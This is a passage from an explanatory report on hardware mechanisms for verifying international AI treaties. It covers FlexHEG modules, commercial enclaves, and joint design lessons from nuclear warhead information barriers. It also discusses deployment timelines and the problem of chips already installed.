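| Processor inside the GPU's memory | model weights and intermediate results | attack or replace the memory, which is difficult | a new type of memory chip |
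| Chiplet or block beside the GPU's circuits | potentially all data and the chip's internal state | alter it in the factory, or attack it with specialised laboratory equipment | a new AI chip |

The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working on the first option. EQTY Lab's system uses keys in the CPU and GPU to sign a record of the software and data in a training run, so that an auditor can later check the developer's logs. The signed record can show what happened in that run, but not what else the chips did. Petrie and Aarne see such systems as a way to begin verification while better hardware is being developed, and to test rule-checking programs that could later move to a dedicated module.

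The second option would give a processor already inside commercial GPUs a dedicated verification role, so it would need little new hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors, and one of them, the GPU System Processor, can access everything in the chip. With new firmware it could act as a guarantee processor, and an attacker would find its signals hard to alter because they stay inside the chip. But NVIDIA would have to write or approve the firmware, and a rival state would have to trust a closed design.

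Petrie and Aarne favour building the module into the network card if a team has no help from a chip maker. The card already handles traffic between servers, often contains encryption circuits and small processors, and can come from a different manufacturer than the GPU. Amazon uses its own network cards, called Nitro, to keep customers' virtual machines apart. A FlexHEG card could therefore be dedicated hardware in an otherwise commercial server.

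However, a network card cannot monitor traffic that stays inside a rack, such as the NVLink traffic among the 72 GPUs in an NVIDIA Blackwell rack. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, one rack could reach MIRI's strict threshold in about 161 days. The card could detect this only by reading the GPUs' memory, and in April 2025 NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked other companies' devices from doing so. NVIDIA would have to make an exception for the card.

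A chiplet, a small piece of silicon in the same package as the AI chip, would be much harder to separate from it. The chiplet could have an open design even if the rest of the chip did not. But each AI chip maker would have to include it in a new product, which would take years and do nothing for chips already in use.

### How secure is secure enough?

Petrie and Aarne want the module to be hard enough to break that most potential cheats would lose more than they gained by doing so. It does not have to be unbreakable, and the level of protection it needs depends on its purpose.

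For *domestic oversight*, the likely cheater is a company, which has to keep the secret within a small group because any employee might report it. Petrie and Aarne compare this with Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in rigging cars to pass emissions tests. They think monitoring software in existing enclaves may be enough here, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the software.

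In treaty verification, the attacker is a state that wants to appear compliant. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the task, and might have helped design the module it is attacking. But it has to leave no trace, so a casing that reveals tampering can be enough if inspectors visit and intelligence agencies look for signs of cheating. As the table of enclosure sizes suggests, an attack that usually goes unnoticed is still risky if the state has to repeat it 32 times.

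*Treaty enforcement* is the hardest case, because a state might openly abandon the agreement and try to remove the restrictions from all its chips. It would no longer need to hide the tampering, and it could assign thousands of experts to the work. The casing would have to disable each chip before anyone could remove its restrictions, and a single software flaw could unlock every chip at once. Petrie and Aarne say that security then depends on how well an attack scales, including its success rate and cost per chip.

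These levels do not cover theft. If the module also has to protect a valuable model's weights, breaking into one device may be enough to steal them, even if all the others remain secure.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor example of imperfect but useful verification, though Petrie and Aarne cite it as one. They say its surprise inspections made cheating harder, but the convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Their general point does not depend on this case, but the Soviet programme shows how many people a state can involve in a violation for years without being exposed.

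### What anyone has built

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a team that was building a demonstration of the design from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend the device to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures power use at high resolution from outside the AI chip.

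The power meter is useful because it could be added to existing servers and its readings are hard to falsify with software alone. But it tests only one of the module's possible sources of information. It does not show that an interlock can handle the traffic of a leading AI chip, or that a sealed casing can keep such a chip cool and survive a serious attack.

In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, one of the FlexHEG authors calls for an open, three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to develop a prototype that works under realistic conditions. Industry would then turn it into a product. The essay argues that companies are unlikely to develop the technology by themselves in time, because none of them has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. Gloria Z is more hopeful about the market. Both could be partly right, since customers are already paying for encryption and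 attestation but have shown little interest in tamper-proof casings.

### The fear of a remote off-switch

A module that can stop a forbidden training run might also let a rival government stop all the chip's other work. FlexHEG could require an *operating licence*, a signed permission that expires after, say, three months, and the chip would stop working without a new one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a licence for general use would be "effectively a remote off-switch". They explain that withholding permission is more reliable than sending a command to stop, because the chip's owner could block the command.

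A state that depended on AI for its economy or armed forces would be reluctant to give anyone that power. The designers' first answer is to share it among several governments. The module could require signatures from several of them before accepting new rules, or accept a licence from any one of them.

Licensing chips through government signatures works better with many governments than with two rivals. If the module accepts either rival's signature, each can license its own chips and ignore the other. If it requires both, each can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. Adding neutral states would help only if both rivals trusted them.

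Another safeguard is a *baseline ruleset*, a set of uses that the module always allows, even without a licence. These might include running small groups of chips and approved versions of existing models. A government that lost its licences could then keep its approved AI services running. But the guarantee is credible only if nobody can withdraw it, so nobody can force the owner to fix a loophole in it either.

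Aarne and Petrie also warn that one state might secretly find a way to bypass the rules on its chips, then refuse to sign the update that would block it. Its rival would still be bound and would need time to break its own modules. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement that relies on verification alone would probably be more stable, since a state that discovered cheating could respond immediately.

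The main reply to the fear that foreign governments could switch off the chips is that a treaty does not need an off switch. A module that only signs reports gives those governments no new power over the chips, and its owner can always refuse to send a report and accept the political consequences. Foreign governments also could not use the module to spy at will, because the owner would know what each report contained.

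An interlock can be programmed not to shut down a chip, but removing its ability to do so is harder. It sits on the chip's only connection to the outside, so it could stop the chip by blocking that connection, whatever the interlock's current firmware does. A suspicious state could demand a veto over firmware updates, but it would still have to trust that nobody had hidden a way to bypass the veto. Alternatively, it could accept only a passive monitor, which cannot interrupt the data, but the verifier would then have weaker evidence.

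## Designing and testing hardware jointly, and the nuclear record

Two rival states must both accept the same module, even if it only signs reports, and neither is likely to accept one that the other designed alone. The obvious solution is to design it together. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on shared devices for checking warheads since the 1990s, and their projects are the closest precedent for an AI module.

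### How two rivals could design one device

Aarne and Petrie describe three approaches. The states could review an existing product, design a new one together, or each supply its own version of a part and have the two versions check each other.

Reviewers of a finished product may miss deliberate flaws. Aarne and Petrie point to DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two cryptographic standards in which people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses. The standards were public, but reading them did not reveal why the designers had chosen particular numbers. In a joint project, engineers who propose a number or a circuit have to justify it to the other side, which can insist on an alternative if the reason sounds weak.

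*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, by Brotz of Sandia National Laboratories, sets out a procedure for such a project. Sandia designs parts of American nuclear weapons. Both states first agree on a list of everything the device may do, and anything else is forbidden. Engineers then check the circuit diagram against the list, the board layout against the diagram, and the finished board against the layout. Each time, they ask whether the device still does everything on the list and nothing else.

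Some of these comparisons are easy. Once both sides have accepted a program, they can compare fingerprints to confirm that a device contains an exact copy. Showing that a circuit matches a written requirement is much harder, and Brotz says many of the tools for this are still experimental or don't exist. To test a tool, one organisation could secretly alter some designs and a second could use the tool to look for the changes. The Bochum researchers tested their chip inspection in much the same way.

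The prover could still doctor individual devices built to a sound design, so the parties would also choose units at random. Suppose the prover builds ten devices to the same design, and the verifier picks one to install and takes the other nine apart. If the prover doctored one device, the verifier has a nine-in-ten chance of taking it apart. If the prover doctored two or more, the verifier is certain to take apart at least one. This works only if the verifier can recognise a doctored device and the prover is never alone with the chosen one afterwards. Brotz would treat even a shop-bought product as the prover's own equipment if the prover was the last to have sole control of it.

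Both sides would then try to break into the device before installing it. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand finished devices extensively, and giving outside researchers randomly chosen devices to try to break. Outside researchers are useful because a state that finds a flaw may keep it secret so it can cheat later, despite the risk that its rival finds and uses the same flaw.

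If the states cannot work together this closely, each could supply a processor built to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the module would lock if their outputs differed. The states would still need a casing that both trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one state's casing inside the other's, or having each state build the casings for its rival's chips, which would give it a good reason to make them strong.

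### Measuring a warhead without revealing it

Before a state gets credit under a treaty for destroying a warhead, inspectors need to confirm that the warhead is real. Measuring its radiation could confirm this, but would also reveal secrets of its design. An *information barrier* is a device that takes the full measurement, analyses it internally and shows only a pass or a fail, usually as a green or red light. Some barriers check agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, which is a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real.

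Arms controllers call the warhead's owner the host, which corresponds to the prover, and the other side the inspector. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that its light shows the true result. These aims conflict in practice. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) points out that the host may want to examine the device without the inspector present, but this would also give the host an ideal opportunity to tamper with it.

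The inspector's main fear is a *hidden switch*. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) explain in *Trusted Processor*, a paper from the Russian weapons laboratory VNIITF and Sandia, that a device with such a switch could give correct results during every test and false ones on a real warhead. They say complete documents would expose a switch in the software but not one in the silicon, so they propose a shielded housing to stop anyone from sending the signal that activates a switch. Their device also always waits for a fixed interval before it displays the answer, because the time a calculation takes might reveal something about the plutonium to the inspector.

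#### What the laboratories built

In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways to verify plutonium in secret forms. American laboratories built a barrier with five computers and demonstrated it to a Russian delegation. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the Russians chose a sample for a repeat measurement, saw the system shut itself down when it was breached, and examined the equipment up close. However, they were mostly observing a device that the American side had built.

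The AVNG, a later device, came much closer to joint design. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), from American and Russian laboratories and the IAEA, set out its requirements in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. The United States paid for the device, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it in the closed city of Sarov. *Testing the AVNG* describes its three lights, which showed whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, a sign of weapons-grade material. For unclassified samples, the operators could switch to an open mode that displayed all the data, so that visitors could see how the device reached its answer.

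VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to Americans and Russians in 2009, eight years after the requirements paper. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) is an account from Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories involved. In the early years the engineers met twice a year, held monthly calls and could email each other freely. Luke concludes that adversaries can design a device together, but that this one took much too long. Staff left and had to be replaced, and the engineers depended on budgets and politicians.

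The Americans may still have had reason to distrust the finished device. Russia built it and, according to Smith and MacArthur's *AVNG* (2019), also produced the plutonium samples used to test it. Luke calls joint measurements on known samples a less than ideal way to gain confidence. A device with a hidden switch of the kind Kryukov and colleagues describe would have passed every one of those measurements.

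Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They built one device to recognise cobalt-60, which stood in for warhead material, and another to measure the ratio of plutonium isotopes. They published the second device's circuit diagrams and software, but its processor was an ordinary commercial part, so the published plans were not enough to check the inside of the chip.

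| Device | Builder | What it checked | Electronics | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB | American laboratories | six properties | five computers with Intel 386 and 486 chips | demonstration to Russian visitors |
| AVNG | VNIIEF, with American money | three properties of plutonium | a shielded room, with more left to software than in American designs | demonstration to a joint audience in 2009 |
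| UK-Norway devices | Britain and Norway | cobalt-60, then the plutonium ratio | an 8-bit commercial microcontroller in the second device | two prototypes and published plans |
| TRIS | Sandia | match with a template of 16 numbers | two computers in a tamper-proof box | successor to a system in American use since 1994 |
| IBX II | Princeton University | match with a template of 12 numbers | a 1970s processor design | laboratory tests on substitute sources |

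No treaty has used any of them. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that no state has tried to prove to a treaty partner that it dismantled a nuclear weapon. New START, the US-Russian treaty signed in 2010, allowed inspectors only simple neutron detectors connected to commercial counters, mostly to confirm that an object was non-nuclear. Such an object has no warhead secrets to protect, so those inspections needed no information barrier.

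TRIS is a partial exception to this record of unused devices. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, trace it to a system that the American Pantex plant has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers. The measurements were good enough for daily work in a plant whose owner trusted the equipment. But the laboratories never produced a device that a host would allow near a real warhead and that a foreign inspector would trust.

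### Common parts or special ones

Nuclear engineers have also debated whether to use commercial or purpose-built hardware. Kryukov and colleagues rejected off-the-shelf computer boards because they have many layers of hidden wiring and need an operating system. They wanted two-layer circuit boards, on which anyone could see every connection, and a small program written in the processor's basic instructions.

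In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser (2016) took the opposite view. They argued that most earlier barriers used unique hardware and software, and that a common platform which many people had tested intensively would be easier to trust. They built a barrier around the Red Pitaya, a commercial measuring board that runs Linux.

Three years later, Kütt and Glaser switched to a very different design. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019), they note that the Red Pitaya's processor and circuit board were proprietary. Their new barrier, IBX II, used an Apple IIe home computer with a 6502 processor, which has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. The chip also dates from the 1970s, so it is unlikely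 to contain a backdoor meant to defeat a warhead detector that nobody had yet imagined.

IBX II sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with a template. If *M*<sub>*i*</sub> is the measured count in band *i* and *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the template's count, the device computes

χ² = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*M*<sub>*i*</sub> − *T*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / *T*<sub>*i*</sub>

and passes the object if the result is below an agreed limit. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times and the same source with a little caesium-137 added 150 times. A limit of 100 separated the two sets. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and the program was about 4,000 bytes long.

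The test showed that a very simple computer can do the job, but not that a government would accept it. Factories still make the 6502, so a host could order a doctored copy today. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray inspection and ways of proving a chip's age. The approach also does not extend to the FlexHEG module, for which Petrie and Aarne would like a processor that does about five trillion operations a second. The 6502 in IBX II runs at a million cycles a second.

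The lesson for AI is that a popular, well-tested product can still be closed to inspection. Kütt and Glaser had to go back about forty years to find a product that was both widely used and fully understood.

### No proof of absence

Cankaya treats the nuclear projects as a warning against chips that two rivals must both trust. Cankaya says three decades of research failed at anything beyond extremely minimal custom chips, and quotes an unnamed review that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. The same passage links to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which is a research article, not a review. It proposes a way to check a warhead while protecting its secrets by physical means, without relying on electronics or software.

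Distrust of electronics is a common reason for such proposals. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) argues that information barriers shift the problem from the warhead to electronics that somebody must check for backdoors. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an alternative that researchers at Princeton have demonstrated. It compares objects by passing neutrons through them into non-electronic detectors. The host loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of the expected image, so a genuine warhead produces a uniform result that reveals nothing. AI workloads are digital, so examining them requires digital equipment.

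The quoted sentence is fair, but it applies to every processor, including those with commercial enclaves. Schneier makes a similar point about cryptography in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*. Experts can show that a cipher is insecure, or report that many clever people have failed to break it, but they cannot show that nobody ever will. A treaty that demanded proof of absence could not use any chip. The sentence is therefore a reason to limit how much depends on one device, not to prefer a commercial enclave over a new module.

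How much doubt to accept is a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither figure came from a seismologist. The two countries could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

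### How far the comparison holds

Cankaya's summary needs a correction. The laboratories built several fairly complex barriers, one running a version of Windows, and the devices generally measured what they were supposed to, but the two sides did not both trust them. Simplicity alone did not solve that problem, since no treaty has used the simpler IBX II either.

This still counts heavily against a jointly trusted AI module. A barrier takes one measurement of one object and turns on a light. A FlexHEG module would have to monitor hundreds of gigabytes of data a second for years, beside a chip that changes with each product generation. Luke also says that cooperative design needs a narrowly defined problem, and that no one can design a measuring system for general use. The AVNG's engineers knew from the start which three facts they had to establish, whereas FlexHEG's designers want a device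 that can enforce rules nobody has written yet, which is a bad starting point by Luke's standard. Two states would have a better chance with a module for one rule, such as a limit on training operations.

On the other hand, no treaty ever created a need for the nuclear devices. US-Russian treaties limited missiles and bombers, and *Nuclear Warhead Verification* explains that inspectors counted warheads only indirectly, through the vehicles that carry them. Negotiators therefore did not need a warhead detector and had no reason to accept an imperfect one. Governments that wanted an AI agreement badly enough might accept more doubt and spend more money. But they may not want one that badly, and Daley warns that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists.

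AI hardware is also much easier to test in public. Few people are allowed to handle a warhead, so developers had to test their equipment on cobalt or on plutonium supplied by the host. Anyone with an AI chip can download an open model, run it beside a prototype module and try to deceive the module. Thousands of researchers could take part without access to any state's secrets. They could not rule out a hidden switch, but they would find many ordinary mistakes that a few laboratories would miss.

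Inspection methods have also improved, as the Bochum group's chip inspections show, but they still cannot completely inspect a modern digital chip. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* describes such an inspection as out of reach.

In *formal verification*, engineers describe a design and its requirements mathematically and prove that the design meets them for every possible input. Suppose a circuit misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second could need 585 years to find it, but an attempt to prove that the circuit always behaves correctly would fail at once. Sandia National Laboratories used formal verification on a security chip for nuclear command and control, and had working parts 15 months after starting the design. The chip has coarse 350-nanometre features, which would also make it easier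 to photograph. However, one country designed the chip for its own use, so the project shows that the engineering is feasible but provides little evidence about whether a rival would trust the result.

A proof about a design also doesn't cover a chip that a factory has altered, or a casing that someone can drill through. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that the states could adapt existing software and processor designs, which they can check afterwards, and concentrate their joint work on the casing, which has no comparable method of proof.

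### Years of attack or a fresh start

If nobody can prove a device secure, confidence has to come from attempts to break it. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, says assurance comes down to whether capable, motivated people have attacked the system enough. Commercial enclaves seem to have a large advantage here, because researchers have attacked them for years and the makers have fixed many of the flaws.

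But much of this record consists of successful attacks, including physical ones that the makers declined to fix. Each finding concerns a particular version, so some earlier testing no longer applies when AMD changes its firmware or Meta replaces the base image of its service. Outsiders have also spent far less effort on the parts they cannot read.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends treating every defence as provisional and repeatedly looking for flaws, fixing both the system and the method that missed them. Commercial enclaves already go through a similar cycle because customers depend on them and researchers can build careers on breaking them. For a treaty module, the two states would have to pay researchers to attack it, and keep paying them after it is installed.

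Researchers could at least learn more from each attack, because they could examine all of a small, open program instead of choosing where to look. The module could also start with some track record if the states built it from open components that others already use. Aarne and Petrie name the OpenTitan security chip and seL4, a formally verified operating-system core. The casing and the combination of components would be new, so the paid attackers should start there. They would have to repeat much of their work whenever the module changed to suit a new generation of AI chips.

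### What AI does to both

AI has made it easier to look for flaws. Anthropic's AI-assisted attack on the HAWK signature scheme in July 2026 is especially relevant to a treaty module because HAWK has the openness that people want from a module. Cryptographers had published its compact mathematical design for others to examine, but earlier reviewers missed the weakness. Years of human scrutiny are therefore weaker evidence of security than they seemed, for both enclaves and modules.

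AI's ability to find security flaws will probably make enclaves less secure at first. Enclaves contain a great deal of code, and a state may have better AI models than the researchers who report flaws to Intel and AMD. It could find a flaw first and exploit it until someone else noticed. Even after a public report, the fix has to reach every server. Gloria Z hopes that AI will also speed up repairs, which is reasonable for software but not for the memory encryption built into existing chips.

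A small module would benefit more. Before sealing it, each state could have its best models examine every line of the program and every gate of the design. Neither would have to trust the other's models, because each could use a short program of its own to check any formal proof the other's models wrote. A state could hide a flaw it found but would gain nothing from offering a false proof, so skill at writing proofs helps both rivals more reliably than skill at finding flaws.

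The proof would still show only that a module met the requirements the states had agreed on. If those requirements allowed a combination of commands that revealed a key, as in IBM's 4758, the module could leak the key even with a perfect proof. AI models could help by searching for harmful combinations before the requirements were final.

AI also makes it riskier for a state to keep a flaw to itself. If one state's model can find a weakness in the module, its rival's model probably can too within months, and the rival could use it to cheat. Both states would have more reason to report flaws early, but they would need to approve repairs quickly, and meeting twice a year, as the AVNG's engineers did, would be far too slow.

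## Cost, lead time and the chips already installed

Even if two states agreed on a module tomorrow, most AI chips would lack one for years. The states could start sooner by switching on security features in chips already sold or by fitting equipment around existing servers. Published estimates for each route rely heavily on judgement, because nobody has yet equipped a country's data centres for a treaty.

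### How long each route takes

Commercial enclaves are the quickest option because many chips already contain the circuits they need. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says enclaves could rapidly bring an important portion of AI computing under verification. Petrie and Aarne also rank software and firmware changes as the fastest option. Neither source gives a date or a price. The main drawbacks for the chips' owner would be slower output and the work of adapting software.

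For equipment fitted around existing servers, Petrie and Aarne think a dedicated project could deploy FlexHEG within two to four years if it fits easily into current hardware. They call this "if" their main uncertainty. They suggest a research budget of $10 million to $100 million, with a rough staffing estimate for each part:

- The sealed casing would take 2 to 10 person-years.
- The guarantee processor would take 12 to 44.
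- A reliable record of each chip's operations would take about 24.
- Software to check that record would take 4 for simple rules, and at least 10 more for complicated ones.

That adds up to between 42 and more than 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts or manufacturing them in bulk. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* gives no such breakdown for its three-year, $30 million FlexHEG prototype.

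The Oxford report is more optimistic about equipment outside the AI chip. It says that simpler devices, such as ones that record fingerprints of network traffic, might take only several months of focused effort. Research on such equipment is still at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from an NVIDIA H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers a data centre's links to the outside world but not the traffic between its chips.

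Building the module into new chips takes longest. Petrie and Aarne guess that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, partly because NVIDIA's major design changes reportedly take about three. According to data from the research group Epoch AI on how quickly new NVIDIA chips displace old ones, older chips would then remain useful for leading AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if chip makers started in January 2027, it would end between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034.

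| Route | Time | Money | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial enclaves | fast, but no date given | no figure | the features are already on sale |
| Simple device outside the AI chip | perhaps several months | no figure | judgement in *Verification for International AI Governance* |
| Retrofitted FlexHEG | 2–4 years | $10 million–$100 million for research | judgement of Petrie and Aarne, if integration is easy |
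| FlexHEG prototype only | 3 years | about $30 million | judgement of Ammann and Dalrymple |
| Module built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years | no total | Petrie and Aarne: a guess at design time, plus Epoch AI's data |

Extra silicon is a small part of the cost. Ansari describes an off-switch design that spreads 10,000 security blocks, each with about 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Together they would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks could also resist attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, but even blocks four times as large would use only 2 per cent of the transistors.

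### The least mature mechanisms

In April 2026, Ansari published a taxonomy of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. It rates how ready each one is (deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative) and how well it suits domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary self-regulation. Its main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available today, but they mostly help a government regulate companies at home. A treaty would benefit more from tamper-resistant counters inside chips, proofs of how a model was trained, and hardware off-switches, all of which still need research.

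Data centre inspections and power metering are exceptions, since both can be used now. Power meters can detect large amounts of computing, though they cannot reliably identify AI training. Ansari rates both methods as well suited to treaties.

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and they leave out the cost of adding the hardware. Ansari says enclaves need more research partly because they could not protect several GPUs working together, but they now can. The physical attacks on enclaves are still a good reason for caution.

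How mature a mechanism needs to be depends on who will attack it. Ansari ranks three kinds of adversary:

- *Commercial actors* would mostly modify firmware or disguise their workloads, and existing defences such as signed firmware can largely deal with them.
- *Well-resourced non-state groups* could also extract keys by measuring a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage to make a security check fail.
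- *States* could open chips and edit their circuits with specialised laboratory equipment, or plant a backdoor in the factory.

Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering but does not prevent it, because even a state could not afford to edit thousands of chips one by one. This is reasonable for attacks that require opening the chip, but too optimistic for today's enclaves, which are vulnerable to cheap attacks on the memory bus.

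Ansari also warns that time is short. Governments can require new features in AI chips fairly easily while only a few companies make advanced ones. Ansari expects that advantage to fade between about 2032 and 2036, based on rough scenarios for how quickly chip-making and distributed training might spread. Developing the missing mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely enough would take another four. If work had started when the taxonomy appeared, it would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034, so a slow project could miss a deadline of about 2032. The development times come from a 2024 report whose lead author, Onni Aarne, also co-wrote the FlexHEG estimate, so the two schedules, though similar, are not independent.

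### A shared data centre for private checks

The Oxford report proposes an intermediate route. Narrow-purpose verification hardware would go in ordinary data centres, and the states would build one *mutually verified data centre* together.

Suppose a prover trains a model under a rule against using certain biological data. During training, the verification hardware records fingerprints of the code, weights and training data. These fingerprints, called *cryptographic commitments*, bind the prover to the data without revealing it. The prover later takes the original data to the shared data centre, where computers confirm that it matches the fingerprints and search it for the banned material. The verifier can keep some of its tests secret, and both sides see only the results.

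The fingerprints could come from commercial enclaves instead of new network hardware, and the shared data centre would work the same with either. The states could therefore begin with enclaves and switch to the network hardware later without rebuilding the rest of the system. They could also use both, and because the two methods would have separate roots of trust, a prover would have to defeat both to submit false data.

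The shared data centre would still need AI chips, which inspectors cannot fully check without destroying them, but both states could guard these chips from delivery onwards. Guarding one building is much easier than guarding every data centre in a country. The prover's data centres would also need inspections, because the fingerprints cover only data that passes through the verification hardware.

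The report rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, but concludes that states could verify them within a few years if they made a serious effort. This judgement of feasibility isn't based on a budget or construction plan. The report leaves open how hard it would be to deploy the network hardware at scale, what it would cost and how long it would take. It also lists a realistic plan for the shared data centre among the research still to do.

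### Old chips do not disappear

All these schedules must account for chips sold before the new hardware is ready. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's AI computing power doubles every year and that every new chip carries a module from year three onwards. By year six, total computing power is eight times what it was in year three, and the one eighth that already existed in year three still has no module.

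More generally, let *g* be the yearly growth factor, *k* the share of old computing power that stays in service from one year to the next, and *f* the share that the states retrofit. After *t* years of fitting modules to all new chips, the uncovered share is

*U* = (1 − *f*) × (*k* / *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

| Illustrative assumption | Share uncovered in year six | Old computing power still uncovered |
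|---|---|---|
| Total doubles every year | 12.5% | 100% |
| Total doubles every ten months | 8% | 100% |
| Total grows by half every year | 30% | 100% |
| Growth stops in year three | 100% | 100% |
| Doubling every year, with a quarter of old chips retired each year | 5% | 42% |
| Doubling every year, with half of old chips retrofitted | 6% | 50% |
| Doubling, retirement and retrofit together | 3% | 21% |

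Fast growth reduces the uncovered share of chips without removing any old ones. For a treaty that limits the size of training runs, the last column matters more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each could do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, one in a thousand of them, working together, could reach MIRI's strict threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 14 hours.

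A successful treaty could make the problem worse. Some proposals would cap chip production, which would leave old chips as a larger share of the total. Petrie and Aarne's schedule also counts old chips as displaced once they are no longer useful for leading AI development. If the treaty holds that development back, old chips will stay useful for longer than Petrie and Aarne assume.

Better algorithms have a similar effect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, one chip in year six could do what would have taken 27 chips in year three.

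Retirement helps only if the chips really leave service. An owner could report old chips as scrapped and move them to another building, so Baker and colleagues suggest tracking samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. Inspectors would first have to find the chips already installed. Epoch AI had located just 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, which is useful but does not show where the chips are.

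Retrofitting could also matter for fairness between the two states. Petrie and Aarne note that some countries cannot buy NVIDIA's newest chips, so a module available only in those chips would be of no use in their data centres. But retrofitting all 20.2 million chips with one device each would be a huge manufacturing job. One device per eight-chip server would reduce the number to about 2.5 million, and one per 72-chip rack to about 280,000, but Baker and colleagues warn that fewer sensors leave larger margins of error.

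Replacing the chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues illustrate the scale by multiplying 4 million H100s, roughly NVIDIA's data-centre shipments in 2023, by $30,000 each, which gives $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips would cost about $600 billion.

If the states could neither retrofit nor replace a chip, they could switch it off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow retrofitted mechanisms but require owners to power off any AI hardware that inspectors could not verify well enough. Inspectors could confirm that a chip was off without trusting the chip's reports, but the owner could no longer use it for any legitimate purpose.

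### Start now or wait for better hardware

Petrie and Aarne see enclaves as a stopgap because hardened modules are years away. They think seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies could make the enclaves more secure. Baker and colleagues similarly think states might start with methods that are easier to put in place and harden AI chips later.

The order makes sense because the checks will need to become more precise over time. As long as training a dangerous model takes a lot of computing, a rough check can detect it. As algorithms improve, a cheater can hide the same training in a smaller share of a data centre, so the verifier needs a more accurate account. If the project stayed on schedule, better hardware would arrive when it was needed more.

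A treaty that starts with commercial enclaves might not move to purpose-built hardware later. Once governments had told the public that the treaty was working, they would have little desire to spend billions replacing the equipment. A prover who had secretly found a way to forge enclave reports would have even more reason to delay the change. Ansari warns that policies which ignore such attackers could create a false sense of security and hold back stronger alternatives.

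False assurance can be worse than no verification, because a state that trusted forged reports might slow its AI development while its rival carried on. With no information about its rival, it might have refused to slow down.

Waiting is also risky, because governments may suddenly want an agreement after an accident or a frightening test result. Barnett points out that nobody knows when it will be too late to restrain AI. He considers a failure of hardware monitoring reversible, but says that creating a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, because a state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. If he is right, weak monitoring now may be better than strong monitoring after such a model exists.

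Without trusted monitoring, states could still verify that chips were switched off. Barnett calls this a last resort because it would also end ordinary AI services and make restraint much more expensive. Governments might then reject an agreement they would have accepted if harmless work could continue. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the US vice-president, JD Vance, as unsure whether America would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too.

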